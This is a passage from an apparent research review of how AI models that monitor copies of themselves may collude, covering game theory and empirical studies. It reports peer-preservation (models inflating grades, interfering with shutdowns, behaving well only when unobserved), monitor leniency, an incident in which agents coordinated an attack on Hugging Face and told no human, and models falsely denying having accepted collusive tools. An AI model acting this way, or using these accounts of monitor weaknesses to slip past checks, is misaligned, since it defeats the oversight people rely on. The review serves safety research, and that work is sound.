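DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation") can cooperate with programs whose code differs from its own. It searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. No program can exploit it, because a sound proof is never wrong about what the other program does.

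Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the maximum proof length is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This circular requirement can be met because of Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. The theorem states that if a formal system can prove that a certain statement is true if it has a proof, the system can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement that both DupocBots cooperate. If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate.

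A program that cooperates by default may not get cooperation in return. CupodBot reverses DupocBot's rule and cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Duclaux and colleagues settled an open problem by proving that when the two meet, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and every proof into an equally long one, so the two must take opposite actions. Since no program can exploit DupocBot, it must be the one that defects. Similarly, a monitor's willingness to stay silent would not help a policy that insisted on proof.

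### Knowing only part of the other program

Language models can't prove theorems about each other's behavior in this way, and they usually have only partial information about each other. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) gave each program a single number measuring how different the other program was from it. Duclaux and colleagues extended the idea to programs that receive a belief, meaning a probability for each program they might be facing.

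They used a library of eight hand-written programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and programs that always cooperate or always defect. A program adds up the probabilities of all the opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold, such as 0.8, called its caution. The programs played a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1.

Duclaux and colleagues defined transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes, and varied it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They used two types of signal, one that made programs with similar behavior hard to tell apart and one that did the same for programs with similar code. For each combination of caution and transparency, they worked out the equilibria and simulated populations in which the more successful programs spread.

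Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. With signals about behavior and a caution of 0.8, both players defected in every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. At a caution of 0.5, the transparency threshold was only 0.14 for signals about behavior and 0.07 for signals about code, while at a caution of 1 it was full transparency. Below the threshold, the populations nearly always ended in mutual defection, though they kept cycling in a few narrow ranges.

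Some outcomes depend on the assumed answer to an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs must be. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold. The numbers also come from eight toy programs, so they don't indicate how much two language models would need to know about each other to cooperate. The finding that partial knowledge can be enough should still carry over.

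For a developer, a theorem in the same paper may be more useful. Suppose a player can always change what it does without changing what its opponent observes. The opponent then can't reward or punish the change, so in any equilibrium without randomisation the player does what is best for it against the opponent's action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means defecting. A monitor is in this position if the developer can change its instructions, or the reward it gets for reporting, without the policy detecting the change. The policy then can't predict with certainty that this particular monitor will stay silent, even if it has learned every habit that the shared weights produce.

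The theorem gives no protection if the copies share a goal. Duclaux and colleagues also prove that any Nash equilibrium without randomisation in the original game remains an equilibrium of the program game, regardless of how much the programs know about each other. When both copies want the misconduct to succeed, collusion is already such an equilibrium. A developer can make collusion harder to reach by keeping the copies ignorant of each other, but can't make it unstable that way.

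### When the copies have different jobs

Most of this theory and evidence concerns two players with the same choices. But a policy chooses whether to misbehave and a monitor chooses whether to report, so "doing the same thing" has no obvious meaning. One way to restore the symmetry is to imagine that each copy chooses a plan for both jobs before a coin toss assigns them. A copy can plan to collude, by misbehaving as the policy and staying silent as the monitor, or to be honest, by behaving well as the policy and reporting as the monitor.

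In the earlier oversight game, successful collusion gives the policy 10 and the monitor 8, an average of 9 across the two roles. A copy that follows the colluding plan when its partner is honest loses 10 in either role. A copy that follows the honest plan gets 0 as the policy and 1 as the monitor, whatever its partner does.

| This copy's plan | Partner colludes | Partner is honest |
|---|---|---|
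| **Collude** | 9 | −10 |
| **Be honest** | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Collusion is stable here at every level of similarity. Mutual honesty is stable only if a copy wouldn't gain by switching to the colluding plan, that is, if 9b − 10(1 − b) is at most 0.5. This holds up to a similarity of about 0.55, or about 0.86 if the policy's penalty for getting caught is 90 instead of 10. High similarity therefore removes mutual honesty as a stable alternative, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma it makes collusion stable.

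Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after two hunters who can each catch a hare alone but need each other to catch a stag. When Kundu and colleagues gave models such a game, most chose the risky joint option without any information about similarity. The similarity score mattered mainly when it was low, because a low score made the models less likely to choose that option. However, the models knew the rules and the payoffs, while a policy has to guess that its monitor is playing the same game.

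The coin toss is also an idealisation, because a real copy knows which role it has. Even a causal reasoner can treat its own inclinations as ordinary evidence about what the monitor will choose. For the policy, the premise that copies choose alike is therefore plausible, but it is untested, because none of these experiments measured how accurate such predictions are across different prompts and roles.

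Similarity matters less to the monitor's decision. The policy has already acted by the time the monitor reads the code, so staying silent is no longer evidence about whether the policy will cooperate. If the monitor's only goal is its own reward and reporting earns more, even an evidential reasoner should report, unless it follows a plan it would have chosen beforehand. A policy that can predict this would expect the report and behave. If the monitor shares the policy's goal, it has a reason to stay silent that doesn't depend on similarity.

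## Lenient monitors that are not plotting

In the theory, a monitor stays silent because it has worked out that silence serves its goals. In recent experiments, monitors have judged bad work leniently without any sign of such a plan. Some of these failures would look like collusion, although the models were probably not scheming.

### Marking one's own work

Khullar and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for self-attribution bias, using four sets of coding and computer-use tasks. In one set, the models fixed bugs from real software projects, and the projects' own tests showed which fixes worked. In another, the researchers planted comments in the code that asked for something unsafe (a prompt injection), and kept only the patches in which the model had complied. The other two sets covered office work such as sorting email, where a model could fall for a scam or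 send a confidential document to an outsider.

The models rated the same actions for correctness or risk on a ten-point scale, either in a fresh conversation or as their own work. In the second case, the researchers showed a patch as the model's previous message or had the model write and rate it in a single reply.

Khullar and colleagues used the AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, so random ratings would score 0.5. The score was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when the patch appeared as the model's previous message, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in one reply.

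The AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so adding a point to every rating would not change it. It fell because the ratings of broken patches rose more than those of working ones.

The drop is probably more informative than the starting level of 0.99, which is surprisingly high given that Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers did little better than chance. A commenter on Khullar and colleagues' post about their results also noticed that most models seemed to rate GPT-5's patches below those of the much weaker GPT-5 Nano.

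With the unsafe patches, the bias affected decisions as well as ratings. In one setting, monitors were five times as likely to approve a patch that carried out a planted instruction when the conversation presented the patch as their own work. In the email tasks, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when it had apparently just sent the document itself. Large shifts towards higher risk ratings also happened, but five to ten times less often. Letting a model reason more before it answered didn't consistently reduce the bias.

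*Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* reports the same bias, even when the model didn't choose the action. Models that researchers had forced to click a phishing link rated the click as 20% less risky than models that judged it in isolation did.

### Being told and being shown

Stating in the prompt that the monitor had written the patch hardly changed the ratings. Khullar and colleagues compared prompts that named the monitor as the author, named another model, or named nobody, and a model's average ratings under the three typically differed by no more than half a point. Models also weren't noticeably more lenient toward code they had actually written, as long as they read it in a fresh conversation with no hint about its author.

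Telling a monitor that it had written a patch produced almost no leniency, although the theory assumed that a monitor would go easy on a copy once it recognised the copy's work. For the bias to appear, the patch had to be in the conversation as something the model had already done. In the coding tasks, the bias mostly disappeared when the researchers put another model's patch in the same position, which led them to conclude that models do recognise their own answers in some way. Recognition may therefore contribute to the bias, but it isn't enough by itself.

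The result is good news for a developer whose monitor is a separate copy of the policy, because that copy reads the policy's actions in a separate conversation, the format that scored 0.99. The design at risk is the cheaper one, in which the developer asks the policy a follow-up question about the work it has just finished.

The null result is much weaker evidence about a scheming monitor. Such a monitor would have good reason to distrust a label, because a developer could put the same label on a planted test. It would also have a motive for leniency, which the models in this study presumably lacked. The models that Kundu and colleagues tested did respond when merely told that their partner was similar to them, but their game rewarded cooperation with a similar partner, whereas a model asked to review code gains nothing by being lenient. Together, the two studies suggest that models use information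 about who their partner is when they have something to gain from it.

Of the four explanations for a bad approval, leniency plainly fits self-attribution bias, because the rating changes while the action stays the same. A developer could easily miss this bias, because developers usually test monitors on a fixed set of examples before deployment, and the two lenient formats also scored 0.99 on another model's patches. A developer who relied on that test would expect the monitor to misrank 1 pair in 100, when it could misrank 11.

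Khullar and colleagues conclude that failures resembling collusion can still occur after a developer has ruled out scheming, and that finding such a failure is not good evidence of scheming.

### Favouritism or a hard question

Earlier studies reported that models prefer their own answers to other models' answers, which would be a problem when a model is monitored by a copy of itself. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated four of those studies with an extra control. Favouritism does harm only when the judge's own answer is the worse one, and this happens mostly on questions the judge finds hard. A judge that can't tell which answer is right will sometimes choose its own by chance.

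The control replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge is just as likely to vote for that one, its first vote had nothing to do with authorship. On a reading comprehension test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 33.5%, but it gave other models' wrong answers 7.6 points more, so the 33.5% is not evidence that it favoured itself. Gemma 2 9B, by contrast, favoured itself on a set of open-ended requests. It gave its own inferior answers an average vote of 43.5%, and 22.9 points of that remained after the correction. Across all the experiments, about half of the reported biases lost statistical significance.

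Much of what looked like favouritism was therefore an inability to judge correctly. When the monitor is a copy of the policy, the two would often make the same errors, because the tasks the policy fails are the ones its monitor is least able to judge. Khullar and colleagues' design avoids this problem, since a patch is equally hard to judge wherever it appears in the conversation.

### Protecting a peer

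A monitor's verdict can have consequences for the model it judges, and those consequences influence how some models behave as monitors. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. The models had to evaluate another AI agent or manage the server that stored it, and doing the job faithfully would get the other agent shut down. Nobody asked the models to prevent the shutdown, and they were told only how well they had worked with the other agent in the past.

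All eight models sometimes protected the other agent against their instructions, for example by giving it a better grade than it had earned or by interfering with its shutdown. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) gives rates for an earlier version of the study with seven models. Gemini 3 Flash stopped a trusted peer's shutdown in 99.7% of trials in one scenario, and Gemini 3 Pro acted to save its peer in up to 97% of trials in another. These are the most extreme results, and rates varied widely between models and scenarios.

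Some models inflated grades only when they thought nobody was watching. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused to do work that would end in a shutdown, called the shutdown "unethical", and sometimes tried to talk the user out of it.

The researchers varied the peer's record to see whether loyalty to a good partner explained the behavior. A cooperative peer had a trust score of 9.5 out of 10, a mixed one 5.2 and an uncooperative one 2.1. Models protected even uncooperative peers, but protected cooperative ones more. For inflated grades, the researchers counted only the excess over a baseline, to avoid counting ordinary marking errors. They also left out any language about how important the task was. Kahn reports that Google DeepMind researchers had traced most earlier cases of models resisting their own shutdown to such language.

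A later replication with five of the models found the same general pattern. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original researchers reran Gemini 3 Flash, they couldn't reproduce their published figures either, perhaps because Google had changed the model, so the 99.7% figure may no longer describe it.

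The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the rates of protecting the human and the AI did not differ significantly. With 50 trials in each condition and rates near 50%, a single comparison has a margin of error of about 20 points, so the replication could have missed a moderate preference for AI peers, but probably not a strong one.

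Larger models in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family, which ranged from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, generally protected their peers less, although the rate didn't fall with every increase in size. More reasoning increased protection in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. If protection came from strategic ability, we would expect it to increase with size and reasoning.

### Solidarity, role-play or a rule against harm

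The original researchers don't know why models do this. Their possible explanations include role-play, patterns absorbed from training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a real motive to preserve other models.

If models felt solidarity with other AI systems, they should protect AI peers more than people. The replication found no sign of this, though it tested only four models. Its result fits role-play better. Human writing has many stories about colleagues who cover for each other, and a model that has learned to continue such stories would protect humans and AIs alike, help a good partner more than a bad one, and hide this from the boss.

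The most natural reading of Claude Haiku's open refusals is that it applied harm avoidance too broadly. This also explains why uncooperative peers got some protection, since a rule against harm applies whether or not the victim is likeable. It doesn't explain why a good record raised the rates of protection, or why other models behaved well only when they thought someone was watching. Different models may well have different reasons for protecting peers.

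Whatever the reason, the behavior is often deliberate. The replication used another model to classify the written reasoning behind the misconduct. In 99% of the cases from Kimi K2.5, the reasoning contained an acknowledgment of a conflict with the instructions, followed by a justification for going ahead.

Results differed in an experiment where the monitor had no relationship with the model it judged. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three models to label 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. They then added one sentence to the prompt, stating that low scores would lead to the retraining of the model that had written the responses, that low scores would lead to its permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to its deployment to millions of users.

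On HarmBench, a collection of requests for harmful content, the verdicts became more lenient in 30 of 36 comparisons and stricter in 3. The largest shift came from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 judging borderline responses. It flagged 33.1% of them as unsafe when the prompt mentioned no consequences, and 23.3% when good scores would lead to deployment. The threat of permanent shutdown lowered the figure by only 2.3 points.

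Solidarity and concern about harm to the other model both predict that permanent shutdown would have the strongest effect, but on borderline responses this wasn't true of any of the three judges. Concern for users predicts that judges would become stricter before a deployment to millions, but all three became more lenient on these responses. The judges seem to have softened whenever the prompt made the verdict sound important. Gupta and colleagues also searched 4,560 pieces of DeepSeek's written reasoning for words about the consequences and found none. Kimi's explicit justifications look like a different behavior, so a developer who finds one of these behaviors in a monitor shouldn't assume the monitor also has the other.

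The experiment on consequences measures leniency, because it changes only the prompt and keeps the responses the same. Peer-preservation is closer to collusion, since a model knowingly defeats the purpose of the oversight for another's benefit. But the peer's fault is usually poor performance, and it neither asks for help nor does anything in return, so the two agents have no plan to agree on.

Peer-preservation supports the premise that a monitor can gain from silence. The theory usually attributed v, the monitor's payoff from silence in the reporting game, to a goal shared with the policy. But a monitor that dislikes seeing other agents shut down has a positive v even without a shared goal, if it expects its report to lead to a shutdown. Using a different company's model as the monitor might not remove this motive, because some models protected even human colleagues. The experiments don't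 show whether a monitor could tell real misconduct from a planted test, or agree on a signal with its copy.

### Everyone's job and no one's

A group of monitors can also fail because each leaves the checking to the others. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) found that, across 12 tasks, teams of agents served business goals better than a single agent did but behaved less ethically or safely. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause.

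In the main experiment, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even a perfect program would have to treat 27 patients to catch 95% of cases, at an average cost of $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how far to put safety ahead of cost.

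Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager divided it among eight coders running the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and only 1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A developer therefore can't use a model's ability or its results on one task to predict how much worse it will behave in a team.

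Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the psychologists' term for when bystanders don't help because others could. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and less likely to notice that it was missing sick patients. When they did notice, they more often explained the problem away or left it to someone else.

Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. The gap fell to 18 points when the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, to 17 when they also controlled for whether any had discovered harm, and to 4 when they added whether any had tried to fix it. Together, the three behaviors accounted for 84% of the gap. Most of the reduction came from adding the repair attempts, so the teams' main weakness may have been that they didn't act on what they found.

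That analysis has limits. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to the outcome of each run, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. On the news task, the three behaviors consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. Every model in the study was a version of Claude.

The same model did better as a single agent, so the teams' failures can't have come simply from inability or from a mistake built into the model. They don't look like collusion either, because the agents had no hidden goal and many were just staying within their assigned tasks. Some showed a kind of leniency by rationalising harm they had seen, but others never looked, so they made no judgement that could be lenient.

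Game theory predicts a similar failure even among players who all want the problem found. Suppose one check is enough to find it, and the effort of checking offsets a tenth of what a player gains from the discovery. A player working alone always checks. With more players, each is tempted to leave the work to the rest. In the equilibrium where all of them check with the same probability, the chance that nobody checks is 1% with two players and about 7.5% with nine.

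The same tendency could undermine a developer who relies on many monitors. In the earlier example, 20 independent monitors that each had a 10% chance of catching misconduct together caught it 88% of the time. If each one relied on the others and its own chance fell to 0.5%, the 20 together would catch it about 10% of the time, about as often as a single monitor working alone.

More checking by other agents didn't reliably restore the teams' performance, even when Srinivasan and colleagues told the reviewers to focus on safety. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety didn't either. The most reliable fix was to give one coder that responsibility, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the job.

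## Collusion observed among groups of AI agents

The agents in those team experiments let problems through without a shared plan. In July 2026, a much larger group of agents planned together, and investigators could read the agents' messages and the reasoning behind them.

### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. It meant each agent to work alone, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it in about five days. About 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

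By one estimate, 30% to 40% of the programs in ExploitGym can't be exploited through the specified flaw. Agents assigned one of these programs looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed while doing so that other agents were running in parallel. One posted a request for help, and within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Most of the work on the board soon became a joint search for a general way to get a passing score on tasks the agents couldn't solve as intended. That search led to the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began took part in it.

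This was collusion by both earlier definitions. The agents communicated and then did harm, as Rose and colleagues' definition requires. They also coordinated on an outcome that suited them and went against the test's purpose, which is close to what Duclaux and colleagues' definition requires.

### Why agents joined

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. Of these, 97 sought information about how the test was scored, 89 sought solutions or records of other attempts, and 25 were influenced by another agent's assignment or a division of labor. Only 21 expressed a wish to help their peers or the group, so most agents joined at least partly for their own benefit.

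Self-interest doesn't explain everything. Some agents ended their own runs, or risked ruining them, in experiments that could only help the others. Recruiters looked for volunteers that had little computing budget left or believed they had already disqualified themselves. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated, but then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

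A sacrifice like this requires very little concern for others. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing its own task and can give it up to raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. It loses 0.02 expected passes and the others gain 3, so it should volunteer if it values another agent's pass at more than about 0.7% of its own. If it had a 30% chance of passing, it would have to value another's pass at 10% of its own. In the earlier review game, a copy had to value its partner's payoff at least a quarter as much as its own for silence to be worthwhile. The sacrifices therefore don't show that a monitor would give up a reward to protect one copy of itself.

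Some agents did consider the risk to themselves. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment cancelled its attempt minutes before submitting its task, because it judged that the danger to its score outweighed the benefit. Training may also help explain why the agents took orders from strangers, since one researcher noted that they had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. The investigation didn't cover how the behavior arose.

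Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents trying to free-ride on the others' work. The payoffs differed from those in single-round laboratory games, where models nearly always defect. An agent usually lost very little by sharing a discovery, and the agents dealt with one another for days.

### Why nobody told a human

A search of the roughly 1,300 available transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that actually did so. Some of them reasoned that reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no way to report but didn't look for one.

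Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. One explained why it carried on: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical objections occasionally changed what an agent did, but the agents raised them with each other. One agent asked the board for permission to email a real researcher about access to a dataset. Another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first dropped the idea.

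If 1,200 agents had decided independently, each with a 1% chance of reporting, the probability that none would report would have been about six in a million. So either each agent was far less likely than that to report, or their decisions were strongly correlated. Correlation is plausible because about 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

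This gives some support to the premise that no one defects, but the agents' situation differed from a monitor's. OpenAI hadn't asked them to watch each other or offered them a reward for reporting, so r would be zero in the reporting game. By staying silent, the agents also kept a useful source of help. A monitor has an obvious way to report and can't excuse its silence by saying that reporting is someone else's job. That excuse is closer to the diffusion of responsibility in the team experiments than to a coordinated plan.

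### Comparison with the theory

The early theory focused on how copies of a model could coordinate without communicating. These agents wrote to each other openly in abbreviated English, so they didn't need focal points or hidden codes. They were also peers facing similar problems, whereas a policy and its monitor have opposed jobs.

Thinking alike still seems to have helped agents communicate. They often understood messages that appeared to contain too little context. Wijk and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the agents being the same or similar models with the same or similar tasks. Schroeder de Witt predicted something like this, describing shared salience as a ready-made codebook. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. But no other agent used the first mailbox, so having the same idea wasn't enough to establish a convention.

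The agents also ran into the forgery problem that Simmons's prisoners faced. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents posted cryptographic keys and sent 429 signed messages. An overseer could still have posed as a collaborator, because the signatures proved only that a message came from whoever had posted the key, and anyone on the board could post one.

Drexler expected large numbers of agents to make collusion harder only in combination with other conditions. In this incident, most of the agents came from one model, had similar aims and could see what others were doing. The attack also didn't need every agent to join, so the agents that decided it was malicious and stayed out did nothing to stop the rest. The incident is a poor counterexample to Drexler's argument, but it shows that having many agents offers little protection by itself.

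### An investigation that relied on AI agents

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI set the scope and could redact non-public information. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and mostly studied events between July 7 and July 13. They estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board in that period, but they couldn't question the main model.

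Wijk and colleagues also had far too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, in effect using an untrusted monitor. The analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One summary failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. The researchers caught no deliberate lies, but weren't confident they would have noticed any. How motives were shared among the 100 agents is especially uncertain because the researchers had no time to check the classifications in detail.

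The broad facts are more certain. The investigators could trace messages on the board to the agents that wrote them, and they could tell that no agent had reported to humans without a subtle reading of motives. But nobody can rerun the incident with one condition changed, as they could in a controlled experiment.

### When the reason to collude goes away

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested whether agents stop colluding when the incentive to collude ends. Two copies of a model checked each other's work in a game designed by Shi, Zhang and Yang. In each episode, both agents looked for bugs in a short program, exchanged messages about what they had done, and accepted or rejected each other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept only after seeing the other's complete log. Each log was at least 2,000 characters long and each message was limited to 200, so an agent that followed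 the rules had to reject. But agents earned 10 points for correctly judging the other's work, and accepting usually earned more than rejecting.

Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted. Once a pair had colluded twice, he saved its history and resumed it under different conditions, so each comparison started from the same past. The study used 15 histories from each of three models, for a total of 1,325 runs. The table shows the share of later episodes that were collusive.

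| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; the reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents told that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for breaking the rule | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and one agent loses its memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |
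| Reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was needed to start the collusion but not to maintain it. The penalty is a weaker test than it looks because it equaled the reward for a correct judgment, so it may have cancelled the gain from accepting good work without making acceptance a net loss.

Wiping one agent's memory was equivalent to replacing it with a newcomer. With the reward off, newcomers never accepted unverified work, but their experienced partners still did so in 56% to 99% of their verdicts. With the reward on, collusion often returned. It formed within five episodes in 13 of 15 Gemini pairs with one experienced agent, compared with 4 of 15 pairs of newcomers. It also returned in 69 of 90 pairs in which the newcomer ran on a different model from its partner.

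Wiping all memory ended collusion only while the reward was off. When the reward continued, all 15 DeepSeek pairs with wiped memories colluded again within five episodes. Similarly, OpenAI erased an earlier message board on July 6 by replacing the system that hosted it, but the main board appeared two days later. The new agents still had impossible tasks and a shared system, and their models had tended to improvise such boards since at least May.

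Of the three controlled studies, this one most resembles a monitor's task, because each agent passes or rejects another's work. But these agents had little to hide for each other. When Cahyono removed the message limit and planted faults in one agent's work, partners that had been colluding accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. They seem to have learned to accept a summary as sufficient evidence rather than to protect their partner. This habit could still help a scheming policy that wrote false summaries, but Cahyono didn't test this.

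The rates may also overstate how persistent collusion is, because Cahyono used only pairs that had started colluding within ten rewarded episodes. All the main results come from one game in which agents kept a full record of their past. A monitor that reviews each action with no memory of earlier ones would have no such record to sustain collusion.

### Accepting an unfair advantage

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested whether agents accept the means to collude when offered it. Models played one of two four-player games and were offered either a private channel to another player or secret strategic hints for both of them. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. An agent that accepted had to choose a partner, and the tool became active only if the partner also agreed.

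Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5 72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused until Zeng and Rudzicz switched to a neutral wording, which still described private, exclusive access but did not mention unfairness. The table gives acceptance rates for these two models and for four newer ones tested later.

| Model | Channel, called unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hints, called unfair | Hints, neutral wording |
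|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Accepting a private channel is weaker evidence of willingness to collude when nobody has called the channel unfair, because a model might see it as part of the game. But simple compliance doesn't explain why the two older models accepted it, since they accepted harmless tools offered with the same neutral wording no more than 37% of the time.

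GPT-4.1 accepted the hints every time when told to maximise its score, but only 14% of the time without that instruction. When the offer raised ethical concerns, none of the larger models accepted more than 16% of the time.

How players used the channel is more relevant to monitors. In one of the games, Liar's Bar, players place cards face down and may lie about them, and only the next player can challenge the claim. Challenging a lie is a little like reporting misconduct. After two players gained a private channel, their challenge rate fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and 73.7% of their messages included a promise not to challenge each other. The hints had a similar effect, but they were instructions to protect partners, so that result shows only obedience.

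The experiment shows that models will agree to overlook each other's deception when they can talk and both gain from it. It doesn't show that a monitor would overlook deception without talking to the other model, or if it were told to report it. The games used four small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the drop in challenges may not carry over to the newer models in the table.

Forming an alliance depended heavily on finding a willing partner. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints but formed an alliance only 3% of the time, mostly because it kept choosing Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused. A policy would face the same obstacle with an honest monitor.

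### Telling agents that someone is watching

A monitor might report more often if it knew that someone was checking its work. The nearest evidence comes from a pricing experiment in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026). Two copies of a small DeepSeek model set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds, with 20 repetitions. The paper measures collusion by the profit gain,

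Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ),

where π is the average profit per firm, πᴺ the profit under competition and πᴹ the profit if the two firms priced as a monopoly. Competition scores 0 and full collusion scores 1.

When instructed to maximise profit, the agents scored 0.442. A warning that the government was monitoring their behavior for collusion lowered the score to 0.278, as did a warning that it was monitoring both their behavior and their thoughts. With a warning about thoughts alone, the score was 0.439.

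The paper calls these effects marginal, but the experiment was too small to establish that. The drop of 0.164 has a margin of error of about 0.22 when the published margins are combined, so the true effect could be anything from none to the near disappearance of collusion. In a version that hinted at the benefits of cooperation, the collusion score rose from 0.323 to 0.621 after the warning about thoughts. That rise is large relative to its uncertainty, but it was one of nine comparisons, which makes a chance result more likely.

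The small model also responded badly when told to avoid collusion, raising its average price from $1.67 to $1.90, further from the competitive price of $1.47. The larger GPT-5.4 followed the same instruction and priced almost exactly at the competitive level. A stronger model might also respond to the warnings about monitoring, but the published GPT-5.4 results don't cover them.

In another test, another copy of the small model acted as a warden that could fine both firms. With two firms, the score fell only from 0.442 to 0.393, well within the margin of error. The setup resembles untrusted monitoring, but the result isn't evidence that the warden favored its copies, because it was told to keep fines as low as possible. Its fines took only about 4% of profits.

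Zeng and Rudzicz's results suggest that newer models respond to observation, at least when an offer is plainly unfair. GPT-5.6 Sol's acceptance of unfair hints fell from 68% to 36% when the prompt said an evaluator could inspect the decision, but stayed at 68% when it said the evaluator could not. Under neutral wording, the model accepted every time in all three conditions. Claude Sonnet 5 refused whenever the prompt mentioned an evaluator, even one that couldn't see its decision.

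None of this directly tests a monitor's choice to report. The pricing agents were in the policy's position, because the warning told them that someone was watching them. To work on a monitor, a warning would have to make it think a suspicious action was more likely to be a planted test, which raises q in the reporting game. Telling the monitor that the developer reads its reports wouldn't do this if the developer had no other way to discover what the monitor had missed.

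Asking the monitor afterwards may not help either. Zeng and Rudzicz asked the four newer models whether they had accepted a tool earlier. Of 456 answers about the collusive tools, 72 were false denials, nearly all given when the observer could see only the model's own report. Claude Opus 5 never denied accepting a tool, while Claude Sonnet 5 always denied it when the observer couldn't check. But Sonnet 5 often denied accepting fair tools too, so its denials weren't specific to collusion.

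## Countermeasures and where each came from

Asking a monitor afterwards whether it colluded gives little protection, so a developer has to change what the monitor gains from staying silent, what it knows about the model it watches, or what it sees. Economists have studied the first two for half a century, because inspectors, auditors and foremen can also profit from not reporting wrongdoing.

### Paying the enforcer

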